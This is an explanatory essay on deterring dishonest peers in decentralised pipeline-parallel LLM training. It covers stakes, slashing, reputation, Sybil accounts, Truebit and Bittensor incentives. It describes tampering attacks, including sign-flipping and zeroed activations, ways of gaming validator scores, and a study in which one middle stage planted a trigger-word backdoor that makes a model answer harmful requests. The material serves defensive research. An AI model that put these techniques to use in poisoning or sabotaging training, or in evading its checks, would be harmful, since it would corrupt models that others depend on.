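# Staking, slashing and reputation as deterrents to dishonest peers in pipeline-parallel training over the internet

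## What can a dishonest stage peer do, and what are stakes, slashing and reputation for?

Companies train most large language models inside data centers, on thousands of chips joined by very fast cables. A smaller group of researchers is trying to train them over the ordinary internet, on computers that belong to strangers. In *Agora*, Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues (2026) describe one such run by their company, Pluralis Research. Over 40 days, 330 contributed machines, mostly consumer graphics cards, helped train a model with 8.6 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. The run was permissionless, meaning that anyone who met the published requirements could join without vetting.

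A network that anyone can join also lets in people who do the work badly on purpose. Some networks pay their participants, usually in the network's own token, which gives people a reason to fake work. The harm a cheat can do depends a good deal on how the network divides up the training.

### One batch through seven stages

A model with billions of parameters may not fit in the memory of a home graphics card. Pipeline-parallel training gets round this by cutting the model's layers into consecutive slices, called stages, and giving each machine one stage. For example, a 28-layer model can be split into seven stages of four layers each. If five participants hold copies of each stage, 35 stage peers share the work.

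A batch begins as text. A peer at stage 1 turns each token (a word or fragment of a word) into a long row of numbers, runs layers 1 to 4 on those rows, and sends the resulting numbers, called activations, to one of the five peers at stage 2. The batch continues from stage to stage until a peer at stage 7 runs the last four layers, predicts the next token at every position, and compares the predictions with the real text to compute the loss, a single number that measures how wrong the model was.

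The peers then work backward through the stages. For each number it received from stage 6, the peer at stage 7 works out how much the loss would change if that number changed slightly. These results are called activation gradients. The peer at stage 6 uses them to adjust its layers and to work out the activation gradients that stage 5 needs, and so on down to stage 1.

A peer in the middle of the pipeline, say at stage 4, performs only two steps. In the forward pass, it receives activations h₃ and computes h₄ = f₄(h₃; θ₄), where θ₄ stands for the weights of layers 13 to 16. In the backward pass, it receives g₄ = ∂L/∂h₄, the gradient of the loss L, and uses g₄, h₃ and its own layers to compute both the update to θ₄ and the g₃ that it must send to stage 3. The peer's only information about the text comes from h₃, and its only information about the later layers comes from g₄.

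The peer therefore sees a large block of decimal numbers. In *Pluralis' Multi-party Training Stack*, Snewin calculates that in a model of 7.5 billion parameters, a single passage of about 4,000 tokens produces 67 megabytes of activations at each stage boundary, before Pluralis compresses them about a hundredfold. The peer never handles the text, the loss or anyone else's layers. According to Pluralis' *Training Architecture*, a worker knows only its own stage and the list of peers at the next stage.

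A peer at stage 4 sends activations forward, activation gradients back, and occasionally some of its weights to the other four peers at its stage, who average them so that the five copies do not drift apart. It can falsify any of the three. In the run that Avraham and colleagues describe, relay programs called trainers carried the activations and gradients between stages. Pluralis has since dropped the relays, and its *What is Agora?* dates the first public test of direct exchange between peers to September 2026.

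### Why data-parallel training is easier to police

Data-parallel training divides the text instead of the model. Every peer holds all 28 layers, processes a different batch, and sends in its parameter gradients (the proposed changes to the weights), which the network averages into one update. *The Life of a Token* (2026), a technical account of training traffic, explains that data parallelism synchronizes across all the machines, while pipeline parallelism only moves numbers between neighbors.

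Data parallelism needs a lot of memory per peer. Quinque, Aboudib and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivised Orchestrated Training Architecture (IOTA)*, note that at large scale it requires servers with several data-center chips, such as eight H100s, which rules out most volunteers. Its advantage is that 35 peers produce 35 estimates of the same thing, so a network can compare them and discard the ones that look wrong. There is a large literature on how to do this.

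Pipeline training offers much less to compare. Lu, Dai and colleagues (2024) point out in *Position* that a stage in a single pipeline receives values only from the stage before it and has nothing to compare them with. If the previous peer sends a block of zeros, the honest peer has to trust them. Having five copies of each stage helps somewhat, since five peers then hold the same layers. But they work on different batches, so their outputs should differ, and a check that does not repeat the work can only test whether an output looks like what honest peers usually send.

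### How one bad output reaches everyone

Suppose the peer at stage 4 flips the sign of every number before passing it on. The peers at stages 5, 6 and 7 then do honest work on a false input. The loss is wrong, and so is every gradient computed from it on the way back to stage 1. All seven peers on the route adjust their layers using these wrong gradients, and the next round of averaging carries part of the damage to the other copies of those layers.

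A false activation gradient directly affects fewer stages than a false activation. If the peer at stage 4 computes honestly on the forward pass but sends back noise on the backward pass, only stages 3, 2 and 1 are directly affected. *SENTINEL* (Dolatabadi, Ajanthan and colleagues, 2026), a Pluralis paper on detecting such tampering, notes this asymmetry and adds that activations are much larger numbers than their gradients, so tampering with them leaves more room to do harm.

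Their measurements support this. They trained a 0.6-billion-parameter model on 128 machines, with a quarter of the peers at each stage malicious and a quarter of those attacking at any one time. Without an attack, the final validation loss was 3.82. When the attackers replaced their activations with zeros and nobody checked, it was 11.76, about what a model would score by guessing at random from a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens. When they replaced the gradients with zeros instead, it was 3.94.

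Lu and colleagues had found similar damage in smaller fine-tuning experiments with a single pipeline of six machines and one malicious stage. On abstracts from scientific papers, sign-flipping at an attack rate of 0.7 raised a 350-million-parameter model's perplexity (a measure of how badly it predicts text) from 23 to 1,384. A rate of 0.3 did no harm on that dataset, so training can sometimes tolerate occasional bad outputs, but the same rate was ruinous for a larger model on a different dataset.

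A second difficulty matters more once money is involved. Dolatabadi and colleagues observe that a distortion can grow as it passes through later layers and set off an alarm only several stages downstream, at an honest peer. A network that took deposits based on that alarm alone would fine the honest peer for another peer's distortion.

### Four reasons to cheat

The same false numbers can come from people who want quite different things. Four motives matter here.

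A **free rider** skips work and tries to be paid anyway. Snewin gives the example of a worker who sends random gradients because they take less compute to produce than correct ones. Zeros take even less, and a peer could also resend old results. When attackers in an experiment by Dolatabadi and colleagues sent activations from 100 steps earlier, the unprotected run ended at a loss of 7.68. A free rider can therefore ruin a model without intending to.

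A **reward gamer** may work hard, but at raising the score rather than doing the work it is meant to measure. In IOTA, a pipeline-parallel training network on Bittensor, validators score the miners who do the training, and Bittensor then pays the miners in newly issued tokens, called emissions. *Scoring, Rewards & Kicking*, documentation from Macrocosmos, the company behind IOTA, lists among the checks whether a miner's activations stay consistent over time and agree with those of other miners on the same layer. Someone who found an easy way to produce numbers with those properties would earn the reward without helping the model. The scoring rule can also encourage bad conduct by people who do all the work. Quinque and colleagues report that an earlier winner-takes-all contest on the same part of Bittensor, in which each miner trained a whole model, encouraged miners to hoard their models.

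The **saboteur** wants to damage the model or stop the run, even if it means losing rewards. They might be a rival or someone who objects to the project, and the network doesn't control what they gain from sabotage.

Finally, a peer can **plant a behavior**, a hidden response such as a backdoor that stays dormant until a particular trigger appears. *Backdoor Attacks on Decentralised Post-Training* (Ersoy, Blagoev and colleagues, 2026) showed that an attacker who held only one middle stage of a small model during fine-tuning could make the model answer harmful requests whenever a trigger word appeared, while its ordinary performance barely changed. This attacker needs the run to succeed, because a backdoor in a failed model is useless, and so has a strong incentive to look like a good contributor.

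One person can have several of these motives at once. A peer can also attack without producing false output, for example by reconstructing private training data from the numbers that pass through its stage.

### Stake, slashing, reputation, and the trouble with many accounts

A **stake** is a deposit that a participant locks up and can lose. **Slashing** means taking some or all of it after misbehavior is established, so a network that slashes needs a way to establish misbehavior, such as a recomputation that fails to match, a vote, or a referee's ruling. **Reputation** is a record of past conduct that affects a peer's future work, pay or admission. This record can be simple. IOTA sets a miner's share of the pay by the total of its scores over roughly the last day. Dolatabadi and colleagues' detector counts each worker's violations, bans a worker at five, and subtracts one after 100 clean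 steps.

A dishonest peer can lose its stake from the first day, but its reputation is worth only the future earnings that depend on it, which is very little for a newcomer and nothing for a peer that plans to leave tomorrow. Both deterrents also depend on the chance of detection, so even a large stake deters nobody if the checks never catch cheating.

Reputation is also a weaker deterrent in networks that do not verify identities, because one party can open many accounts, known as **Sybil identities**, and abandon any that gets a bad record. IOTA allows a ban on a whole operator, but the ban can cover only the accounts that the network can link to that operator. Stakes are less vulnerable to this problem because each new account needs its own deposit.

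Many accounts can also defeat the checks themselves. Where a network judges a peer by comparison with others at the same stage, whoever controls most of that stage decides what normal looks like. Dolatabadi and colleagues' method needs an honest majority at every stage, and they prove a condition under which random assignment delivers one. With S stages of d peers each, every stage keeps its honest majority with probability at least 1 − ε as long as the number of malicious peers b satisfies

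b ≤ dS/2 − S·√((d/2)·ln(S/ε)).

For seven stages of 50 peers and a 1% chance of failure, the condition allows about 85 malicious accounts out of 350. For the seven stages of five peers in the example above, the right-hand side is negative, so the condition guarantees nothing. Three malicious accounts at the same stage are already a majority there. The bound is conservative, but it suggests that Sybils are mainly a concern at stages with few peers.

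### Deterring, removing and preventing

People who write about these networks often run together three different aims.

**Deterrence** succeeds if someone considering cheating weighs the consequences and decides to stay honest, which requires that they care about what the network can take away. Occasional audits may be enough to deter them.

A dishonest peer is removed only after its attack has begun, so detection needs to be fast. In Dolatabadi and colleagues' experiment, the detector banned a peer sending zeros as activations after six or seven steps on average, but took over 200 steps to ban some peers that sent subtly altered gradients. They reject random spot checks because some attacks can damage training within a few steps. Removing the peer does not by itself undo what it did, so a behavior already trained into the weights stays there.

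**Prevention** makes the attack impossible, or at least stops false numbers before anyone uses them. Pluralis runs the first and last stages on its own machines, so no outsider can falsify the loss at its source. Lu and colleagues proposed that each stage keep a copy of the previous stage's layers and recompute that stage's output before continuing. Dolatabadi and colleagues estimate that duplicating the work halves the network's throughput, which is why designers look for methods that use less compute.

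A ban can serve two of these aims, because it removes a dishonest peer and may deter others who expect to be banned. Evidence of one effect is not evidence of the other. Dolatabadi and colleagues say their detector is meant to deter, but the attackers in their experiments were programs that attacked regardless of consequences. The results therefore show how well the detector finds and removes such attackers, but not whether it would deter anyone.

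The three networks combine these tools differently. IOTA pays miners according to their scores and can expel them, either automatically for low scores or by an operator's decision. Under Gensyn's design, a referee would settle disputes about whether a worker computed correctly, and a worker who did not could lose its stake. Pluralis asks for no stake and checks a joining machine's software before admitting it. Its *Overview* of the current system lists defense against peers who try to disrupt training as future work.

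## How large must a penalty be to make cheating unprofitable?

A free rider at stage 4 saves electricity and graphics-card time by sending made-up numbers instead of running its layers. Whether a penalty stops it depends on how the expected loss compares with that saving. Economists of crime usually start from Becker's *Crime and Punishment* (1974), a reprint of a 1968 essay. Becker assumed that a person offends if the expected benefit is higher than what the same time and resources would bring elsewhere. If an offense is worth Y to someone who risks a punishment worth f with probability p, its expected utility is pU(Y − f) + (1 − p)U(Y), where U converts money into satisfaction. Raising either p or f lowers that sum.

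The reasoning fits free riders and reward gamers, who want the pay, much better than it fits saboteurs.

### The condition, with numbers

Suppose the network pays a peer r per period, such as a day. Honest work costs the peer c_h per period, and cheating costs a smaller amount, c_l. The network audits each period's work with probability q, and an audit detects bad work with probability d, so the probability of detecting cheating in a period is p = q × d. A peer that fails an audit loses that period's pay r, its stake S, and V, the value of the future earnings that depend on its good standing.

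An honest peer finishes the period with r − c_h and still has its future, worth V. A cheat keeps r and V if it escapes, which happens with probability 1 − p, and forfeits the stake if it does not. Either way it has spent c_l. The two expected results are:

honest work: r − c_h + V

cheating: (1 − p)(r + V) − pS − c_l

Subtracting the second line from the first shows that honesty pays when

p × (r + S + V) > c_h − c_l.

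The left side is the expected loss from cheating, and the right side is the compute that cheating saves.

Suppose a peer is paid r = 10 per period and spends c_h = 6 to do the work honestly or c_l = 1 to cheat. Its profit per period is 4 if it is honest and 9 if it cheats undetected. If the network audits 5% of the work and an audit detects 90% of cheating, the probability of catching a cheat is p = 0.05 × 0.9 = 0.045. Cheating saves 5, so the peer's total loss when caught, r + S + V, must exceed 5/0.045, or about 111. For a peer with no reputation to lose (V = 0), the stake S must therefore exceed about 101, which is ten periods' pay or 25 periods' honest profit. If the peer also has future earnings of V = 20 at risk, a stake of about 81 is enough.

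The penalty must exceed about 111 because that is what a peer saves by cheating every day until an audit catches it. At p = 0.045, this takes 22 days on average, and the peer saves 5 on each day. If the network could take only the day's pay, p would have to exceed one half, and the network would have to audit about 56% of all work.

Several published designs use a version of this condition. *Repeated-Game Security for Restaking-Based Verifiable Inference* (2026), which covers services that sell AI answers backed by a deposit, gives it as c·α·S ≥ Δ, where c is the chance of an audit, α the fraction of the stake S that the service slashes, and Δ the computing cost that the cheat saves. This version leaves out lost pay and reputation, and its baseline assumes that audits never err. The service slashes a fraction of the provider's *current* stake, so the deterrent weakens after each slashing.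 With a stake of 250, a fraction of one half and a 5% chance of an audit, the expected loss is 6.25, enough to outweigh a saving of 5. After one slashing the stake is 125 and the expected loss is about 3.1, so cheating becomes profitable unless the network expels the peer or makes it top up the deposit.

The required stake falls if careless work earns less even when no audit catches it. Barbaccia, Vhaduri and Dibbo (2026) derive, in *Quantum-Resilient Decentralized AI Economies*, a bound for networks that pay by quality score. The stake must be at least the compute saved minus the pay lost through lower scores, all divided by the detection probability times the fraction slashed. If lower scores reduced a cheating peer's pay by 2 per period in the example, the net saving would be 3 and a stake of 67 would be enough. If they reduced it by 5 or more, no stake would be necessary. This pay reduction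 helps only where the score follows the quality of the work, so it does little against a reward gamer.

The value of d matters as much as the audit rate. In *SEDULity* (2025), a scheme that spot-checks segments of a training job, a check catches a dishonest segment with probability 1 or 0.5, depending on what the cheat claimed about that segment. A sensible cheat will make the claim that is caught only half the time. Lowering d from 0.9 to 0.5 raises the minimum stake in the example from 101 to 190.

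### Rare audits or large stakes

A network that audits less often can deter cheating equally well by requiring larger stakes. The table uses the figures above and assumes that an audit costs 6, the same as honest work, because it repeats that work.

| Audit rate (q) | Audit cost per peer per period | Minimum stake, V = 0 | Minimum stake, V = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.06 | 546 | 526 |
| 5% | 0.30 | 101 | 81 |
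| 10% | 0.60 | 46 | 26 |
| 20% | 1.20 | 18 | none |
| 50% | 3.00 | 1 | none |

*The Theory of Public Enforcement of Law* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2005) shows that if people care only about average gains and losses, the cheapest policy is the largest possible fine with a correspondingly low chance of detection. Whenever the fine is below its maximum, the authority can raise it and inspect less often, which lowers enforcement costs without changing behavior.

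Becker noted a common view among people with judicial experience that offenders respond more to the likelihood of punishment than to its severity, and showed that this would mean offenders like risk. Early estimates for seven felonies, based on data from US states, pointed the same way. Old figures on crimes such as robbery and burglary are weak evidence about graphics-card owners. But if people who work for volatile tokens do like risk to some degree, a 1% audit rate with a stake of 546 would deter them less than a 10% rate with a stake of 46, even though the expected loss is the same.

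### Reputation as future earnings

Reputation enters the inequality as V, the future profit a peer loses if it is expelled. If a patient peer earns an honest profit of 4 per period and can never return after expulsion, V grows by 4 for each additional period it expects to stay. Once it expects to stay for 26 more periods, V is above 101 and the network needs no stake to keep it honest.

However, reputation alone no longer covers the gap in this example once fewer than 26 periods of training remain. With a day as the period, that happens about two weeks into a 40-day run like the one Pluralis held. A peer with a good record does best to defect near the end, when it has few future rewards left to lose. Paying part of each day's reward only after the run finishes would help, since the delayed pay works like a stake.

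The other weakness is that a peer can change its name. Friedman and Resnick (2001), in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, modeled this with strangers who meet in random pairs. Two players who cooperate get 1 each. A player who cheats a cooperator gets 2 and leaves the other with −1, and if both cheat, both get 0. In each period, newcomers replace a fraction α of the players. If names are permanent, nearly all players cooperate when everyone cheats whoever misbehaved in the previous round. If names are free, a player can cheat, take a new name and be treated as an innocent newcomer, so this punishment no longer sustains cooperation.

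Cooperation can still survive through a custom that Friedman and Resnick call paying your dues. Veterans treat newcomers badly often enough that nobody gains by switching to a new name. They prove that, in a large population where players occasionally make mistakes, no other stable arrangement produces substantially more cooperation. The loss compared with full cooperation is α/(2 − α), where α is the fraction of players who turn over in each period. This is about 5% if a tenth of them turn over, and it falls on newcomers who have done nothing wrong.

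In a training network, the value of a peer's reputation, V, can be no larger than the cost of coming back under a new name. Suppose a banned peer can open another account and return to full pay after half a day. The ban costs it half a day's profit, or 2, so its reputation is worth only 2, however long and clean its record. The minimum stake is then 99 instead of 81. To make reputation worth 20, the network could pay every new account 6 instead of 10 for its first five days, leaving new accounts no profit in that period. Honest newcomers would lose that profit too.

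Friedman and Resnick propose a solution that keeps people anonymous. An intermediary gives each person only one pseudonym per community, using a cryptographic signature that hides which pseudonym went to whom. Someone still has to check that each applicant is a distinct person, and permissionless networks exist partly to avoid such checks.

Free accounts can lower p as well as V. Li and Dahmani (2023), in *Can Blockchains Reliably Train Machine Learning Models?*, prove that if joining is free, one party can satisfy any rule that confirms a record by counting distinct accounts. The price of an account therefore limits the reliability of any audit that ends in a vote of accounts. They conclude that a vote's weight has to depend on a stake or some other scarce resource.

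### Reputation-weighted slashing

Some designs use reputation to set the size of the penalty. One rule comes from Huang, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *TRUST*, a design in which people and programs check the reasoning of language models. Each human auditor has a reputation score ρ between 0 and 1. After every vote the score moves toward 1 if the vote was correct and toward 0 if it was wrong:

ρ_new = (1 − γ)ρ + γ × (1 if correct, 0 if wrong),

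where γ sets how quickly the past fades. A wrong vote leads to a fine with probability

p_slash = p_min + (p_max − p_min)(1 − ρ).

Auditors with poor records therefore pay for more of their mistakes.

Huang and colleagues consider a reward of 6 for a correct vote and a fine of 8, with p_min = 0.2 and p_max = 0.5. An honest auditor who errs 30% of the time earns on average 0.7 × 6 − 0.3 × 0.5 × 8 = 3 per vote, while an auditor who always votes wrongly loses 4 on average. Huang and colleagues put the chance that the honest auditor fails to profit over a day of 1,440 votes at below 10⁻⁸⁰. A bound that small holds only if mistakes are independent, but an auditor with a consistent misunderstanding will repeat the same mistake all day.

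The calculation also assumes that every auditor faces the highest fining rate. An auditor with a perfect score faces a rate of 0.2, so a deliberately wrong vote costs it 1.6 on average rather than 4. If γ is 0.1, ten wrong votes in a row raise the rate only to about 0.4. An auditor that spends months earning trust in order to abuse it therefore faces the lowest rate.

Applying the same rule to stage peers would substantially change the stakes in the earlier example. Assume that a detected cheat always loses its pay and future earnings but loses its stake only with probability p_slash. A newcomer at the 0.5 rate would need a stake of 202. For a peer with a perfect record, that stake means an expected loss of only 40, so its future earnings would have to be worth another 61 to keep it honest. If the peer can return under a new name within a day, its future earnings are worth far less than that.

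Lui, Sun and colleagues describe Fraction AI, a marketplace for training data, in *SoK* (2024). The marketplace gives contributors with good records priority and higher pay, while poor submissions lower a contributor's reputation and can lead to slashing. Higher pay for a good record raises V without reducing what a cheater forfeits, so this looks like the safer of the two arrangements.

### Honest peers who fail an audit

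The analysis so far assumes, as Barbaccia and colleagues do, that audits never fail honest work. That is doubtful in training, because two graphics cards can return slightly different results for the same calculation. For a network that answers users' questions, *Proof of Sampling* (Zhang and Wang, 2024) removes these differences by requiring fixed-point arithmetic and giving both machines the same random seed. Without such measures, an auditor has to decide how large a difference counts as cheating. Honest peers face a further risk when an alarm goes off downstream of the cheater.

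Let e be the chance that an audit wrongly fails honest work. An honest peer now faces an expected loss of its own, and the condition becomes

q × (d − e) × (r + S + V) > c_h − c_l.

With e = 5%, the minimum stake rises only slightly, from 101 to 108, but honest peers are noticeably worse off. Each has a 0.25% chance per period of losing its whole stake by mistake. Over 100 periods, about 22% of them will lose it, and each loss equals 27 periods' profit.

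One remedy is to have a second auditor repeat any failed audit and to slash only if both audits fail. If the auditors' errors are independent, they wrongly condemn honest work 0.25% of the time and correctly condemn bad work 81% of the time. The minimum stake then rises to about 114, and the share of honest peers who lose a stake over 100 periods drops to just over 1%. Here too, the errors may not be independent, because a mismatch caused by the peer's type of card will appear in both audits.

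The network cannot forgive every failure that looks like an accident. Friedman and Resnick observe that if players could escape punishment by claiming they made a mistake, others would misbehave and make the same claim.

Large stakes burden honest peers more than their average losses suggest, because most people dislike a small chance of a large loss. Polinsky and Shavell find that the more people dislike risk, the stronger the case for lower fines and more frequent detection, although detecting more often costs the enforcer more. This is a reason for a network whose audits sometimes fail honest peers to choose the lower rows of the table.

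### Stakes that people cannot afford

A stake of 101 is a month's honest profit for someone with one graphics card. The network returns it at the end, so an honest peer loses only the use of the money in the meantime, but someone who doesn't have the money can't join. Friedman and Resnick analyze the same problem with entry fees. In their example, a fee matters a hundredth as much to rich players as to poor ones. A fee high enough to keep the rich honest keeps the poor out, and often the best available fee excludes some players and still fails to deter the richest. They see one advantage of fees over forfeitable deposits, which need a central authority to decide who has misbehaved.

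The penalty a network can impose is also limited. Polinsky and Shavell point out that a fine cannot exceed the offender's wealth, and that deterrence falls short whenever the right fine would be larger. In a permissionless network the limit is lower still, because the network can take only the deposit, unpaid earnings and future access that it controls from an anonymous account. A network that accepts small deposits must therefore audit more often. If a peer can post only 40 and has no reputation, r + S is 50, so p must exceed 10% and the audit rate must rise to about 11%.

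### Why auditors stop checking

All of these figures depend on someone carrying out the audits, and auditors have costs too. *Demystifying Incentives in the Consensus Computer* (Luu, Teutsch and colleagues, 2015) described this problem in blockchains such as Ethereum and named it the verifier's dilemma. The miner who adds a transaction collects a fee, but every other miner is supposed to check it for nothing. If checking takes long, miners who do it fall behind in the race for the next block, while those who skip it risk building on an invalid chain.

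The example has a similar problem. Suppose an auditor spends 6 to repeat a peer's work and earns a bounty B only when it exposes a cheat. If a share x of peers cheat, checking is profitable when x × d × B > 6. Even if the auditor collects the entire slashed stake of 101, x must be above 6.6%. When fewer peers cheat than that, profit-seeking auditors stop checking, the audit rate falls, and cheating becomes profitable again. A larger stake lowers the level at which cheating settles, but never to zero. Zhang and Wang cite an earlier analysis with the same outcome, in which participants in most existing systems do best by cheating some percentage of the time. *Looking for Attention* (2025), a paper on random tests of whether validators are paying attention, notes that the dilemma persists even with strong penalties for fraud.

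*EigenAI* (2026), a design for AI services whose answers others can recompute exactly, shows how funding for checks can run short. In a full challenge, a committee repeats the computation. If the results don't match, the operator loses its stake, part of which goes to the challenger and the committee. They receive no such income when operators are honest. The design adds random light audits, which small bounties from usage fees may fund, but these audits cannot slash a stake. By the inequality above, a light audit therefore puts only the operator's pay and future business at risk, unless it leads to a full challenge.

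### Truebit's planted errors

*A scalable verification solution for blockchains* (Teutsch and Reitwießner, 2017) presents Truebit, a system built around this problem that lets people pay strangers to run computations too large for Ethereum. Teutsch and Reitwießner reject two simple fixes. A flat fee for checking attracts people who collect it without checking, even if the fee is raised. A reward for finding errors works only if verifiers expect errors.

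About once in every thousand tasks, Truebit makes the worker, called the Solver, submit a wrong answer on purpose so that verifiers have errors to find. Nobody can predict which task it will be, and a verifier who reports the planted error wins a jackpot. Since only one task in a thousand pays, the jackpot has to cover the cost of checking all thousand. If each check costs 6, the jackpot must be at least 6,000.

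When a verifier disputes an answer, it and the Solver search for the first step on which they disagree. The Solver publishes fingerprints of the computation's state at evenly spaced points, and the verifier picks the first one that differs from its own. They repeat this within the disputed interval until one step remains, which Ethereum's miners recompute. With ten points per round, a computation of a million steps takes six rounds.

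The jackpots create a new incentive to cheat. If a Solver's deposit were 10 ETH (Ethereum's currency) and the expected jackpot 1,000 ETH, one person could submit a false answer, report it from a second account and gain 990 ETH. Teutsch and Reitwießner therefore require a deposit larger than the sum of the task's expected jackpot and the cost of a dispute. The jackpot also shrinks steeply as more challengers claim it, which makes it less attractive to report one error from many accounts.

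Customers would have to pay an estimated verification tax of 500% to 5,000% of the cost of each task, so a training run would cost between six and 51 times as much as the training itself. A training network would also have to plant errors only in the copies it sends to auditors, not in the live pipeline.

Later work keeps parts of the idea. *A Predictable Incentive Mechanism for TrueBit* (2018) replaces the jackpots with several Solvers for each task, all of whom must submit an answer, so none can ignore the task. *BAR Nash Equilibrium and Application to Blockchain Design* (Reynouard, Gorelkina and Laraki, 2024) shows that fines combined with forced errors can make honest checking stable again in a blockchain where a committee votes, even when some members are malicious.

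### Random re-checking with a stake

Zhang and Wang's protocol, Proof of Sampling, needs no planted errors. A randomly chosen server answers a request without knowing whether anyone will check it. With a fixed probability, the protocol then picks a second server at random, which computes the same request without seeing the first answer. If the answers match, both servers receive the normal reward. If they differ, all nodes in the network vote, and any server they find dishonest loses its stake.

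This removes the verifier's dilemma because the second server earns its pay by giving the right answer, whether or not it catches a cheater, and it risks its own stake if it guesses. Checking is therefore worthwhile even if nobody has cheated for a year.

Zhang and Wang prove that honesty is the only stable outcome when

p > C / ((1 − k)(R + S)),

where p is the chance of a re-check, C the cost of running the model, R the reward, S the stake, and k the share of servers that one party controls. With k = 0 and a cheat who computes nothing, this is the earlier inequality without V. The factor 1 − k allows for the chance that the second server belongs to the cheat. If one party controlled a fifth of the servers in the running example, the minimum stake would rise from 101 to 129.

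The extra computing is small, about 5% at a 5% re-check rate, against Truebit's 500% or more. This saving depends on strong assumptions, including Zhang and Wang's assumption that two answers match only if both servers are honest or they are colluding. Two servers that run the same smaller model to save money will also match without colluding, because the fixed arithmetic that makes honest answers identical makes theirs identical too. If that shortcut became common, an honest server's answer would stand out, and a vote among servers that had taken the shortcut would decide whether it was penalized.

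They also assume that everyone in the network knows both the function and its input, which suits a finished model answering questions. A stage peer's function changes at every training step. To re-check a step, the second machine needs the activations the peer received and the exact weights it held at that moment, so the network has to store or resend both for any step it might later audit.

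## What does a miner on Bittensor stand to lose?

Most miners on Bittensor post no deposit. They pay a nonrefundable fee to join, and a miner later caught cheating can lose only its pay and its place. In the inequality p × (r + S + V) > c_h − c_l, the stake S is zero for these miners, so deterrence depends on the pay r and on V, the future earnings that require good standing.

Bittensor is a blockchain that hosts many separate markets, called subnets. IOTA runs on one of them. Another, Templar, trained models by the data-parallel method. Each subnet's owner decides what work the miners do and how validators score it. The chain combines the validators' scores and pays out emissions accordingly, without checking the work itself. The network's main token is TAO, and each subnet also has its own, called alpha.

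### From scores to emissions

Each validator regularly publishes a list of weights, one for every miner it has evaluated. The chain turns these lists into payments with an algorithm described in Bittensor's *Yuma Consensus*. A validator's influence depends on its stake, which can include tokens that other holders have delegated to it. For each miner j, the algorithm finds the consensus weight W̄_j, normally the highest weight that validators with at least half of the stake support. It cuts any weight above that level and adds up the rest:

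R_j = Σ_i s_i × min(W_ij, W̄_j)

where s_i is validator i's share of the total stake and W_ij is the weight it gives to miner j. The miner's share of the miners' emissions is R_j divided by the sum of R over all miners.

Suppose a coalition holds 30% of the stake and also runs some of the miners. Its miners do 10% of the useful work, and the honest validators give them a weight of 0.1 and the other miners 0.9. The coalition's validators do the reverse. The consensus weight for the coalition's miners is 0.1, because 70% of the stake supports no more than that, so the algorithm cuts the coalition's 0.9 to 0.1. The coalition's miners get R = 0.7 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.10, and the honest miners get 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.66. The coalition therefore receives 13% of the miners' pay, compared with 34% without the cut.

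A coalition with more than half of the stake would set the consensus. Even below that level, manipulation is easier to hide when honest validators disagree. In Bittensor's simulations, for honest validators to keep a 60% share of the stake, honest miners had to do 60% of the useful work when validators' scores agreed perfectly and 73% when scores typically varied by 40% of their average. Templar found that scores for training work vary a good deal.

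### Whose stake is at risk?

The stake belongs to validators and the people who delegate to them. *Incentivizing Permissionless Distributed Learning of LLMs* (Lidin, Sarfi et al., 2025), which presents Templar's scoring system, describes stake as tokens placed at risk and mentions penalties for dishonest validators. The Yuma Consensus documentation uses the word "slashing" for a penalty that reduces a validator's rewards but does not take its tokens.

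Half of the emissions that the algorithm divides go to validators and half to miners. A validator earns its part through bonds, which measure how much of each miner's support came from that validator. When a validator gives a miner more than the consensus weight, the algorithm can shrink the validator's bond with that miner. In the example above, with this penalty at its maximum, the coalition would hold 30% of the stake but earn only about 8% of the validators' rewards. Its share of the stake would then shrink as other validators' holdings grew faster, but it would keep every token it started with.

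Miners need no stake to receive a score, so the protocol does not slash miners or validators in the way that Truebit or Proof of Sampling depends on. A miner mainly stands to lose its fee and future pay.

### The price of a place

According to Bittensor's *Registration burn*, each new registration multiplies a subnet's fee by 1.26, and the fee halves every 360 blocks, or about 72 minutes. By default it stays between 0.0005 and 100 TAO, although subnet owners can change all of these settings. If the fee is 1 TAO, three people who register in quick succession pay 1, 1.26 and 1.59 TAO.

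Because the registration fee rises with each new account, registering ten at once would cost about 35 times the starting fee. The fee returns to its old level about 24 minutes after a registration, so if nobody else were joining, one person could add 60 accounts a day at the starting fee. On an idle subnet at the default minimum fee, that would cost about 0.03 TAO a day. The fee limits Sybil identities mainly on busy subnets, where other people's registrations keep it high.

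According to Bittensor's *Mining* guide, a subnet normally has 256 places, and validators can take up to 64 of them. When a subnet is full, each newcomer displaces the participant with the lowest emissions. The chain protects newcomers from this for 4,096 blocks by default, about 13.7 hours, and many subnets set a longer period. If every participant is still protected, a newcomer displaces the one with the lowest emissions anyway.

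The protection keeps a new miner from losing its place but doesn't guarantee it any pay. The chain credits emissions about every 72 minutes, so the miner has around 11 pay periods to earn something before it can be removed. A free rider whose score is zero from the start earns nothing in that time but keeps its place.

Eviction also depends little on whether a miner is dishonest. A miner that submits garbage can stay indefinitely without pay if the subnet has empty places, while an honest miner with slow hardware may be the first evicted from a full one. According to Bittensor's updated mining guide, an evicted miner loses its place "and nothing else".

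Because an evicted miner can register again under a new name, V is at most the new fee plus what the miner loses while re-establishing itself. If the fee in the running example is 20 and a new account earns nothing for half a day, being caught costs 10 in pay, 20 for the fee and 2 in lost profit. The daily chance of catching a cheat must then exceed 5/32, or about 16%, to deter cheating. A subnet that scores every miner several times a day could reach that figure if its scores reliably exposed cheating.

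An established record might add to V. The mining guide claims that an established miner earns more than an identical newcomer while the newcomer's bonds build up. In the published formulas, though, bonds affect only validators' earnings, so any advantage for the miner would have to be indirect, for instance if validators prefer miners they already have bonds with.

### Collateral since July 2026

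The fee is a weak deterrent because, according to Bittensor's guide to the fee, a miner that has paid it "has nothing left at stake". Bittensor's *The V437 Upgrade* (2026) describes miner collateral, introduced in July 2026, which lets a subnet owner lock up to 95% of the fee in the miner's account, as alpha, and burn only the rest. The miner gets the locked part back by earning emissions. With a release rate of 1, each alpha it earns frees one alpha of collateral.

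Validators who believe a miner is cheating stop scoring it, according to Bittensor's *Registration collateral*, and nobody rules on whether it did cheat. The miner's emissions then stop, and so does the release of its collateral. The remaining collateral stays frozen, but the release resumes if the validators change their minds. Frozen collateral still belongs to the miner, who gets it back as TAO if the subnet closes, according to *Miner registration collateral*, a guide from Taostats, a company that tracks the chain.

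This is close to slashing, except that nobody receives the money. Validators therefore can't profit from a false accusation, but they also get no bounty for finding a cheat. Their only financial reason to check carefully is the reward they earn for scoring miners as other validators do.

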